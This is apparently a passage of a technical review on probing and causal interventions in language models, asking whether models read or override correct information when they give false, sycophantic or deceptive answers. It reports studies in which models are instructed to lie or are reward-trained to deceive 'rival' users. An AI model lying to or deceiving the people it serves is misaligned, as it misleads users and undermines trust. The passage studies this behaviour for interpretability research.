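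Truth has only two values, so erasing it should take far fewer directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that the repeated projection also changes activations in random ways, and that two newer methods are more selective. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate the class averages, and LEACE removes all linearly decodable information about the property while changing the activations as little as possible. The researcher also has to choose a neutral value. If true statements average 6 along the truth direction and false ones average 4, a value of 0 is far below that of any ordinary false statement, and the midpoint, 5, would be a better choice.

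**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, *h* + *αθ*, where *α* sets the strength. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the effect on the answer depends on the angle between *θ* and the boundary at which the model switches answers. A direction can therefore separate true from false statements well but barely affect the answer. Steering can also reveal inversion, as in work Laubrock cites where steering along a direction that identified a concept promoted the opposite behaviour.

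A single direction can also miss information specific to each question. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, adding an average direction corrected only 8 of 42 wrong answers in Qwen2.5-7B, while copying question-specific states worked much better. But the researchers intervened at layer 27 of 28, where a whole state contains a nearly finished answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra information was about cause and effect.

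**Path patching** changes what one component receives from another and leaves all other connections alone. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as extending patching to the connections in a model's computation. Suppose one head writes the truth signal at the full stop and two later heads read it. The researcher can give one later head the signal from the Canberra run while the other still receives the signal from the Sydney run. Researchers can use this method to detect routes whose effects cancel.

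**Distributed alignment search** (DAS) learns which directions to swap. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, describes DAS as rotating the activations into new coordinates, swapping the first *k* of them between two runs, and adjusting the rotation until the swap produces the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. In the original version, the researcher has to find *k* by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that learns *k* during training and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

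The training target matters when the model answers falsely. If the researcher trains DAS to turn "Yes" into "No" on pressured runs, it can succeed by finding directions that represent anything that controls agreement, including the user's insistence. It would be safer to train DAS on unpressured pairs, with the target answer set by the truth of the claim in the source run, and then apply the same directions to pressured runs without further training.

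The table shows what each intervention supports on a run where the model answers falsely.

| Intervention | If the margin changes | If the margin does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a state from an unpressured run | Later layers can respond to this state, but the swap may also have removed pressure | The correct information was already there, or nothing later responds to it |
| Corrupt the state with one from a matched true claim | The score depends on something here that differs between the claims | Later layers do not use the difference from this position and layer, unless other components compensated |
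| Erase the truth direction | The score depends on this direction or on other information removed with it | The score does not depend on what the erasure removed, but copies or non-linear information may remain |
| Steer along the truth direction | The model can respond to this direction at this dose | The score does not depend on this direction here, but the model may encode truth along another |
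| Patch one path | This connection carries information that affects the score | This connection does not, but others may |
| Swap a subspace found by DAS | Some subspace here can control the answer as predicted, perhaps by a route the model does not normally use | The search found no suitable linear subspace here, which may mean only that the training failed |

### Truth directions before and after Marks and Tegmark

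Marks and Tegmark also ran an early and influential test of whether models use a truth direction. They trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then intervened while the model labeled statements about the meanings of Spanish words "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the probe's direction to the middle group of activations when the statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. They scaled the direction so that adding it would make the probe score the average false statement like the average true one.

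Let PD be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the normalised effect was

(PD_false, steered − PD_false) / (PD_true − PD_false)

so a value of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled genuinely true ones. The formula for true statements is the mirror image.

| Source of the direction | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
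|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the direction between the average true and false activations had about twice the effect of the direction from logistic regression, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Classification accuracy therefore did not show which direction would affect the model more.

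The direction in the last row came from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, yet it had a large effect. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so the model may have been responding partly to how plausible a statement seemed. Negated Spanish statements, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", would be a better test because their correlation was −0.89. A direction for plausibility should push the model the wrong way on these statements.

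This experiment shows that steering can affect the model's ordinary judgements of truth. The model was under no pressure to answer falsely, so the result doesn't show what happens when it gives a sycophantic answer or lies.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after instructing the model to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions, or "features", from a large dictionary. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False margin responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

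Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Part of this difference arises because the researchers had selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random features 1.0%. Since features chosen only for their alignment with the probe still had much more effect than random ones, doing better than random features is a weak test.

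In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features also changed answers mostly in one direction, with 86 going from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy, which was 40% before the intervention, did not rise. If the model had been inverting the truth to deceive, we would expect removing the truth signal to weaken both wrong "True" answers and wrong "False" answers. The result looks more like the model losing a general tendency to answer "True". The researchers intervened at the last token of the prompt, near the layer where earlier work could best decode the model's upcoming answer, so these features may represent that answer rather than the truth of the statement.

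All the altered answers were still valid, meaning they were either "True" or "False". This rules out gibberish, but a model that had started answering "False" to everything would also pass the test.

### When the intervention creates the effect

A patch can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, illustrates this with a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden values are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third affects the output in normal use.

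Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). A researcher wants to copy in information from a run with input 5, where the hidden values are (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction halfway between the first two values, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third value. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the first value to activate the second, which is never active in a normal run.

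The paper reports a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributed little to the answer, and swapping its whole activation moved the logit difference 8% further from zero. Yet swapping the activation along a single direction, found with DAS, moved the logit difference 46.7% of the way to zero. Researchers should be suspicious when one direction has a large effect but the component as a whole appears to have none.

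To check, they split the direction into a part that the block's output matrix ignores and a part that can affect later layers. If the model normally used this direction, patching only the second part should have had nearly the same effect, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction from the residual stream passed the same test, since removing the ignored part reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

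*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that information a model uses will normally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so the test can reject good explanations. Its example is the third hidden value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of that value's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, while patching the third value itself raises it to 5.

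This result depends on the length of the vector. If we restore it to length 1, as the original paper's definition of patching requires, the output is 5. The same calculation also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network can affect its output. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though for a different reason from theirs. Real MLP blocks have many directions that affect later layers, so the test can be more informative there.

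They also object that the patches in GPT-2's MLP blocks changed at most 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. However, a patch can have a substantial effect without changing the answer, so the 46.7% still needs an explanation.

Part of the disagreement is about what an intervention should reveal. Wu and colleagues regard an unexpected route as a genuine discovery about the network's causal structure. But the existence of such a route isn't enough to explain a particular false answer, because the model may not have used it on that run. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a test can't be checked against known answers.

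Large steering doses carry a similar risk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the model's normal range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can also activate hidden pathways. Two sensible precautions are to keep the dose within the range that ordinary true and false statements cover and to check whether smaller doses have proportionally smaller effects. But an activation can stay within the normal range along one direction and still be abnormal overall. In the copying network, an ordinary run with input 5 also produces the patched value along the misleading direction, and only the combination of that value with the others is abnormal.

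### When the intervention hides the effect

If the margin stays the same, another component may have compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B caused another to increase its effect. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the earlier explanation that models learn backups because of dropout cannot account for this result.

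*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two kinds of self-repair in GPT-2 small, in which other heads compensate when a researcher disables the heads that copy the correct name. Backup heads attend more to the name and copy it instead. Other heads, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier layers already predict, lower it less because those layers now predict it less strongly. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

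Replacing a head's output with a realistic one doesn't prevent the rest of the model from compensating. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced heads' outputs with their outputs on other text and still found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The paper compares each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the total change after replacing it. If a head directly contributes 2 logits but replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up for 1.5. The repair was usually incomplete here too, so the researcher needs enough examples to distinguish the small remaining change from zero. Holding the later components at their original values prevents them from compensating, but it also removes any genuine effects that pass through them.

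The researcher may also intervene too late, after the model has copied the information to other positions. Laubrock exchanged activations between versions of the same model from different stages of training. From the middle layers onwards, exchanging activations at positions after the text transferred the change in judgement, but exchanging those at the text itself did not. In a late layer of the Sydney example, changing the activation at the full stop after the user's claim might have no effect if attention heads have already moved the signal to the words "Am I right?". A stronger test would change the activations at every position after the city name, starting in an early layer.

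Several layers may also contribute to the same signal, so no single layer has much effect. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several adjacent MLP layers together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects. Patching a group of layers can therefore reveal an effect that single-layer patches miss, but it doesn't show which layer is responsible.

Finally, a probability that is already near zero can barely fall, so measuring it can hide an effect. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Using probability, they missed a head known to work against the correct answer, but they found it when they measured the logit difference. The same problem arises when a user's insistence has already made the correct answer very unlikely. If removing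 the truth signal lowers the margin from −7 to −9, the probability of the correct answer falls from about 0.0009 to 0.0001, which is easy to mistake for no change.

A researcher can guard against several of these errors by applying the same patch to unpressured prompts that the model answers correctly. If the patch has no effect there either, the researcher may have chosen the wrong place or direction, or other components may be compensating. If it has a clear effect without pressure but none under pressure, the patch evidently works, and the pressure plausibly stops the answer from depending on the signal.

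## Evidence that correct information can go unread

To show that a model left correct information unread, a researcher has to show that the information was present when the model gave the false answer, and that changing it in those same runs would not have changed the output scores. Several preprints from 2026 conclude that models contain information they don't use, but most of them show that the information was present more convincingly than they show that changing it would have had no effect.

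### Erasing one copy of a date

The clearest null result comes from date arithmetic, not from false statements. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (*When and How Long?*, 2026) asked models questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. They trained a probe to find each date's place in the year in Gemma 2 2B. Because December 31st is next to January 1st, the probe predicts the sine and cosine of the date's angle on a circle representing the year. At layer 1, it accounted for 98% of the variation in these values.

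The researchers then deleted the probe's two directions from the activations at that layer. Accuracy on the duration questions, which had been 42%, fell by only 0.6 percentage points. They also used a trained search to find four other directions at the same layer, and deleting those reduced accuracy to 0%. Deleting four random directions lowered accuracy by 0.04 percentage points on average.

The paper calls this search distributed alignment search, but it deletes directions instead of swapping them between runs. A supplement says it looks for the directions whose removal does the most damage. The main text says the opposite, that it minimises the model's loss on the correct answer, but that would be unlikely to produce a drop to zero.

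In three other models with up to 9 billion parameters, deleting the learned directions lowered performance by 44 to 51 points. Gemma 2 2B also showed the pattern on single-digit addition, where deleting the probe's directions did not lower performance but deleting the learned ones lowered it by 68 points.

### What an angle of 88 degrees means

Fadnavis and colleagues measure how far apart the two sets of directions are with what they call the readout–mediator angle. The readout is the subspace that the probe uses, and the mediator is the subspace that the search found. For two single directions *u* and *v* of length 1, the angle is arccos |*u* · *v*|, which is 0° if they lie along the same line and 90° if they are perpendicular. For two subspaces with *k* directions each, we find the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and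 so on. The measure is the average of these *k* angles:

θ̄ = (1/*k*) (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)

In Gemma 2 2B, the average angle between the probe's subspace and the damaging one is about 88°, roughly what chance would produce. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the squared cosines between two random *k*-dimensional subspaces average *k*/2,304. For *k* = 2, the typical angle is arccos √(2/2,304) ≈ 88.3°. The probe's directions are no closer to the damaging ones than random directions would be, so the angle is not evidence that the model separates the two subspaces.

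An angle near 90° doesn't show that the model ignores a direction, as the researchers acknowledge. Their own comparisons illustrate this:

| Directions deleted at layer 1 | Average angle to the learned directions | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's directions | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Four random directions | about 87.6° | 0.04 |
| The four along which activations vary most | 86.7° | 18.5 |
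| The four to which the answer's loss is most sensitive | 85.3° | 5 to 6 |
| The four learned directions | 0° | 42 |

The angle for the directions of greatest variation is within a degree of the random value, yet deleting those directions removes almost half of the model's accuracy. The paper derives a limit on how much damage a deletion can do at a given angle, but this limit assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, and real activations don't. The 0.6-point drop, rather than the angle, is therefore the evidence that the probe's directions go unread.

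The model must be using both dates, because it answers 42% of the questions correctly and could not do so without them. Twelve month names can differ along as many as eleven directions, so deleting two of them need not make any two months look alike. The probe also accounted for 96% of the variation in Pythia 1.4B before any training, presumably because even random weights give different dates different activations. When the researchers also erased the sine and cosine with LEACE, a more thorough method, accuracy rose by 1 point. So the model seems to use the date in some other form, without needing the copy that the probe reads.

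We know less about what that other form is. With the learned directions deleted, none of the model's answers began with a number, so the deletion may have disrupted how the model processed the question rather than how it handled dates. Accuracy on plain addition and counting stayed at 100%, so the deletion didn't disrupt everything.

For our purposes, the experiment's main weakness is that it concerns how a model computes durations, not why it gives an answer that contradicts its own information. Accuracy also can't show any effect on the 58% of questions the model already got wrong, which are the runs we most want to examine.

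### Few changed answers among mostly correct ones

*Convergence Without Understanding* is weaker evidence for unread information. Its probe predicts whether a model will solve a reasoning problem. When trained on one model and tested on another, the probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% when the researchers shuffled the labels and 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over the stronger baseline is therefore about 3 points.

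A signal that the model is likely to fail also isn't contrary information, because it doesn't indicate which answer is correct. And the researchers deleted the signal on problems that all or most of the models had solved, so there were few false answers for it to contradict.

The 1.5% flip rate comes from the five problems, out of 800, that all 14 models solved. Those problems give at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer. The paper acknowledges that this limits the test. On the 224 problems that at least ten models solved, the rate was 5.5%.

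The paper reports these effects as flip rates rather than changes in the margin, so it could have missed effects too small to change an answer. Zeroing a single attention head flipped up to 63% of the answers in one small model, so the answers could be changed, but zeroing a head removes far more than a signal about correctness. Without margins, the experiment doesn't establish whether the models used the information.

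### When a repair fails

Basu and colleagues base their argument on failed attempts to correct Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. Each of the four methods they tried corrected at most a minority of the clinical hazards that the model had missed. They calculated their 53-point gap by subtracting the percentage of hazards that the model flagged (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%).

This subtraction is misleading because the share of hazards a model flags depends on its threshold for flagging them, while the AUROC does not. A detector with the same AUROC as the probe could also flag only 45% of hazards if its threshold were high enough. If its scores for hazardous and benign cases followed bell curves of equal width, it would then raise a false alarm on about 0.1% of benign cases. Subtracting the detector's 45% from its own AUROC would still give a gap of 53 points.

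A fair comparison gives the probe and Qwen the same false-alarm rate. Qwen flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases, or 16%, so a high threshold can't fully explain its misses. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the probe would catch about 97% of hazards at a 16% false-alarm rate, compared with Qwen's 45%. The difference is close to 53 points only by coincidence.

The gap could be smaller than it looks, because the researchers classified the model's replies by keywords and missed some that recommended urgent action in the third person, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined parser raises the share of detected hazards from 45.1% to 72.9%.

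The probe may also have relied on where a case came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's AUROC was already 0.954 at layer 3, which suggests that wording contributes too. Scoring the probe separately on each source would keep this shortcut from raising its AUROC.

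Even if the probe finds hazards, a failed repair doesn't show that this information went unread. As in the toy model, slightly boosting outweighed information may not change the answer, and boosting inverted information makes the answer worse. The researchers counted corrected replies, so they would have missed the effect of a boost too small to change the answer, and could have mistaken a worse answer for a failure of the method.

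In one of the four repairs, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and raised 20 features associated with hazards. No classifications changed, even when they doubled the strength, and raising random features changed none either. They suggest that later layers compensated. But about 1,455 features were active at each token, so changing 20 may have been too weak to test anything.

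The most successful repair gives some reason to think the output does depend on hazard information. It pushed the activations along the direction that separates caught hazards from missed ones. At half the maximum strength, it produced a net gain of 10 correct classifications among the hazardous cases, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6.

The same direction had a cosine of 0.50 with the one that separates hazardous from benign cases. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The hazards that Qwen caught therefore tended to carry more of the hazard signal than the ones it missed. We would expect this if the output depended on the signal and the signal was sometimes too weak. But alarming words in the prompt could also strengthen the signal and separately trigger a warning.

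### The correct word on failed runs

A stricter test checks for the correct answer in the same runs where the model fails, because answering related questions correctly doesn't show that the model had the answer in those runs. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B could report every fact about eight pictured items when asked about each separately, but chose a combination that met all the stated constraints only 19.75% of the time. They note that the separate questions and the combined one involve different computations, so the facts may not all have been represented correctly when the model chose.

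*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports probes of failed runs. The prompts assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, repeat "banana" 12 times in filler text, then ask for the first key's value. The model chooses among about 50 single-token words. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct word on 20% of prompts. When it named a wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer identified the correct one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The same kind of probe halfway through the network was correct only 8.3% of the time.

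The probe picks one word out of 50, so it recovers the correct answer itself, not just a sign that the model's answer is wrong. It did worse with 512 tokens of filler, at 39.0%.

Karim and colleagues call these errors procedural hallucinations, meaning that the model fails to carry out an instruction although the prompt contains everything it needs. They distinguish two ways of failing. In a gating error, the model's top token isn't one of the candidate words at all. In a binding error, it names the wrong candidate, which they attribute to a failure to route the correct value to the output. They measure routing with a ratio,

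η = *I*(*V*; *Y*) / *I*(*V*; *H*)

where *V* is the correct word, *H* is the final activation and *Y* is the candidate with the highest score. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A low η means that the activation carries much more information about the correct word than the chosen word does.

But this definition counts outweighed information as unused. Suppose "apple" always came a close second to "banana". The model's choice would then reveal almost nothing about the correct word, and η would be close to zero, even though the information raised the score of "apple" every time.

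With the shorter filler, the model may have read the correct information on failed runs but still scored the repeated competitor higher. The correct word scored highest among the candidates on 25.5% of prompts, far above chance, so the information did reach the output on some runs. In a similar experiment, the correct word trailed the best wrong one by 1.8 logits on average, a modest gap given how often the filler repeats the competitor. With 512 tokens of filler, the gap grew to 7.3 logits. A researcher could test whether the information affects the scores on failed runs by comparing the correct word with the roughly 48 candidates that never appear in the prompt as a value. If the correct word reliably outscores them, and assigning a different word makes that word outscore them instead, the model has read the assignment and the repeated competitor has outweighed it.

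The paper's patching results don't establish whether the model used the correct information. Karim and colleagues compared prompts with misleading filler to prompts with random filler but the same keys and values, so their patches trace the influence of the filler, not of the correct word. They conclude that late attention layers restore the correct answer and late MLPs corrupt it.

The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the numbers. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, inserting the last MLP's output from the successful run into the failed one lowered the correct word's margin by 3.3 logits. The MLP's original output in the failed run was therefore better for the correct word than the replacement. This may be because the MLP weakens whichever word is ahead. In Llama, the same replacement slightly raised the margin.

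A result from Gemma-2-2b-it suggests that correct information was outweighed. On a related task with misleading filler, ablating one attention head lowered the correct word's margin over its competitor by 0.32 logits, so that head had been helping the correct word.

Karim and colleagues also found that, with 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. Because this places new copies of the value near the question, the result shows that the model can use a nearby copy, but it doesn't show what happened to the distant one.

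### Lies that require the truth

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies models that lie in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit's value. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and telling rivals the opposite. The trained model answered falsely on every rival trial. It replied with one of two letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so it couldn't succeed by always giving the same letter.

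A probe for the true bit, fitted only on ally trials, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. The probe could have learned either the true bit or the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are the same on ally trials. They are opposites on rival trials, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had come to represent the falsehood as true. When Jayabahu fitted the probe on both kinds of trial, its AUROC was 1.000 in all three training runs. It also had about twice as many examples, but the result still shows that the bit remained decodable. The same ambiguity could help explain why a probe in *Not Just RLHF*, fitted only on runs without pressure, scored far below chance.

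Steering along the direction from this second probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. Yet the model must have used the bit, because it can't reliably give the opposite of a changing bit otherwise, and Jayabahu acknowledges that a successful policy must use it. Therefore, even when steering has almost no visible effect, the model may have used the information.

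There are at least two possible explanations. The probe may have detected a copy of the number in the prompt that the model keeps but doesn't use for its answer, much like the unread copy of the date. The count of truthful answers may also have missed a smaller effect, because it started at zero and could rise only if the scores changed enough to reverse a choice. Jayabahu recognises a related problem when comparing reward-trained models with models that were only instructed to lie. Low-dose steering affected neither group, and the bit stayed decodable after ablation, so neither test could show whether the groups differ.

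In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, however, stronger steering raised the share of truthful answers to rivals to 56.9% on trials where the bit was 1. But Jayabahu pushed the activations in the same direction on every trial, which could simply have made the model favour one answer. Reversing the bit's representation separately on each trial would avoid this problem.

Two other models in the same study come closer to leaving the correct information unread when they answer falsely. Under the same kind of training, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to always tell allies the truth but give every rival the same value, whatever the bit was, so about half of their answers to rivals were false. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial again recovered the bit perfectly on rival trials. Changing the bit in the prompt therefore changes the correct information but not the answer to a rival, and does so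 without the risk of pushing the activations into an unnatural state.

Of these results, only the date experiment and the constant answers are positive evidence that a model can leave decodable information unread. In the date experiment, the model leaves one copy of the information unread but evidently uses the information in another form. The experiments on clinical cases, correctness signals and long prompts only fail to show that the model used the information. The clinical and long-prompt results fit at least as well with the model reading the information but giving other information more weight. Gemma's reliable lies to rivals are not a case of unread information.

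The bit could still influence the scores even though the answers are constant, as happened with the model that answered YES to every logic question. Comparing the gaps between the two answers' scores, as in the logic task, would reveal this. If the score of the model's usual value leads by the same amount whether that value is true or false, and no opposing effects cancel out, the answer doesn't depend on the bit.

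## Evidence that correct information is read and then overridden

A reward-trained Gemma model gave every rival the opposite of a secret bit, so it must have used the bit. Similarly, a model that is instructed to lie and labels true statements "False" and false statements "True" must have some way of telling them apart.

To make this exact, suppose that a model's labels don't depend on whether the statements are true. It then says "True" equally often to true statements and to false ones. If *r*_true is the share of true statements that it labels correctly, and *r*_false is the share of false statements that it labels correctly, then

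*r*_true + *r*_false = 1

A model that always answers "False" scores 0 on true statements and 1 on false ones. A model that guesses at random scores ½ on each, and one that always gives the wrong label scores 0 on each. If the two scores sum to far less than 1, the labels therefore depend on the truth of the statements or on something closely correlated with it, such as how plausible they sound. In the toy model, this corresponds to a negative *w*, which means the information is inverted.

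A sum near 1 is harder to interpret. A model that lies about half the statements and is honest about the rest also has a sum of 1, although it may have used the correct information every time. The argument also works only when there are two possible answers. A model that has to lie about the capital of Australia can name almost any city and be wrong, whether or not it uses the information that the capital is Canberra.

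Some models don't reach a low sum when told to lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked seven open-weight models to label statements, first honestly and then as a "dishonest AI assistant" that must assess them incorrectly. The table shows how many simple affirmative statements each model labelled correctly.

| Model | Told to be truthful | Told to be deceptive |
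|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |

The paper's caption doesn't make clear how the deceptive condition is scored, but the figures fit other studies, which found that Llama-3.1-8B lies readily when told to. Only the first two models clearly reverse the truth, although Long and colleagues write that all of them do so systematically. Gemma-2-2B scored within about a point of 50% on six of the seven sets of statements, as it would if it gave the same label every time, and Mistral-7B mostly ignored the instruction. Even though the prompt told Gemma-2-2B to lie, a false answer from it is therefore poor evidence that it used correct information.

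### Undoing the instruction does not reverse the truth

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) tried to find where Llama-2-70b-chat changes a true answer into a false one. They kept only statements that a smaller model from the same family labelled correctly and confidently, so the larger model's errors were unlikely to come from ignorance. When told to lie, the larger model tended to put filler words before "True" more often than before "False", which biased its next token towards "False". The researchers corrected for this by starting the reply themselves with words such as "The statement is definitely". With the most effective lying prompts, the model then labelled fewer than 5% of statements correctly, and its accuracy was low on both true and false statements.

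They next ran each statement under an honest prompt and copied attention-head outputs from that run into the lying run, at the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23, out of 80, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then tested the patch on 50 scientific statements, leaving out one head at a time, and found 46 heads whose omission made it less effective. Patching only those 46 heads, 0.9% of the total, raised accuracy on the full set of scientific statements to 83%, compared with 4.4% without the patch and 96.2% under the honest prompt. Patching the same heads raised accuracy above 50% in 20 of 24 combinations of prompt and topic. Patching them at only the last position raised accuracy to just 8.8%, so the patch did not work simply by copying a finished answer into that position.

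These patches did not reverse the truth signal. The honest and lying runs use the same statement, so they differ only in the instruction and its effects. Undoing those effects, like removing a user's pressure, can restore the correct answer whether the model had inverted the information, given more weight to something else, or not read it.

Campbell and colleagues also used a version of LEACE to erase linear information about whether the statement was true from five layers at a time. If the model inverts this information, erasing it should move accuracy towards 50%, up from about 4% under the lying prompt and down from about 96% under the honest one. They report that erasing it from most groups of layers made no noticeable difference, and that erasing it from layers 19 to 23 or 25 to 29 had the largest effect. But they don't discuss the two prompts separately, and they erased the information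 only from the last 15 positions, so copies may have remained elsewhere.

The model's behaviour is better evidence of inversion than the interventions are. Changing the statement from true to false while keeping the instruction fixed reliably reverses the answer. The patches show which heads carry the effect of the instruction, but not which component combines that effect with the statement's truth value.

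### Directions that turn around

Campbell and colleagues also trained probes for truth on the heads' outputs under the honest prompt, then tested them under the lying prompt. In early and middle layers, many of these probes were still about 90% accurate. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell, in some cases to 10%. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it.

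In a recent preprint, *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they computed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, once under an honest prompt and once under a lying prompt. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, then perpendicular, and almost opposite in later layers. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction, of which the researchers wrote 156.

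The directions are parallel at one stage, which is good evidence that the correct information was present. Yang and colleagues discarded runs in which the model did not follow the instruction, so the information had formed in runs that ended in a false answer.

The later reversal is weaker evidence, for the same reason as the reversed probe in Jayabahu's game. Late activations encode the upcoming answer, and the model gives opposite answers under the two prompts, so the direction would reverse however the model reached its answer. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal could concern truth, intent or just the answer tokens. Long and colleagues' probes have the same problem, since they predict the label the model should give, which is always the opposite of the truth under the deceptive prompt.

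Yang and colleagues also copied average attention head outputs from lying runs into honest ones. As they patched more of the influential heads, up to 30, the answers and the directions shifted together, while patching random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the two changes probably share a cause, not that the reversal causes the lie. The same reversal appeared when the model had to describe an object's location from another person's viewpoint, so it is not specific to falsehood.

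They also report the late reversal for instructed sycophancy, where the system prompt tells the model always to agree and the user then states a wrong opinion. The user's true-or-false label for each statement is therefore always the opposite of the truth, so a model that copied the label without using the truth at all would produce the same reversal. For instructed lying, the low accuracy rules out this explanation because the prompt contains no label to copy. For instructed sycophancy, the early parallel stage suggests that the correct information was present, but it is undecided whether the model used it to answer.

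### Lies in answer to open questions

A later study, *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), traced how a model produces a lie when many false answers are possible. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Tell a lie or deceive the user", followed by a question about the capital of Australia. They applied the logit lens at every position, including the fixed markers that separate the user's question from the model's reply.

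At the question mark, "Canberra" was the top token in late layers. At one of the markers, the lens showed false answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and at the last position the model produced "Melbourne". The model therefore formed the correct answer before giving a false one, even though the instruction to lie came before the question. This is one example, but the researchers report similar traces for other prompts and questions.

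They then disabled parts of the computation on about 200 prompts. Setting the outputs of MLP blocks at the markers to zero, in five-layer windows between layers 1 and 15, often made the model tell the truth. The same ablation had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth. Blocking attention from the markers to the subject of the question, such as "Australia", disrupted lying most at around layer 10, while blocking attention to words such as "lie" disrupted it most at around layers 11 and 12. The combined result seems to reach the last position at around layer 13.

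Huan and colleagues describe three stages, based on these results and a direction that separates lying runs from honest ones. Up to about layer 10, the model mostly processes the question. Between layers 10 and 15, it combines the subject with the instruction to lie, and later layers refine the result. They found a similar sequence in Qwen2.5-7B, at somewhat later layers.

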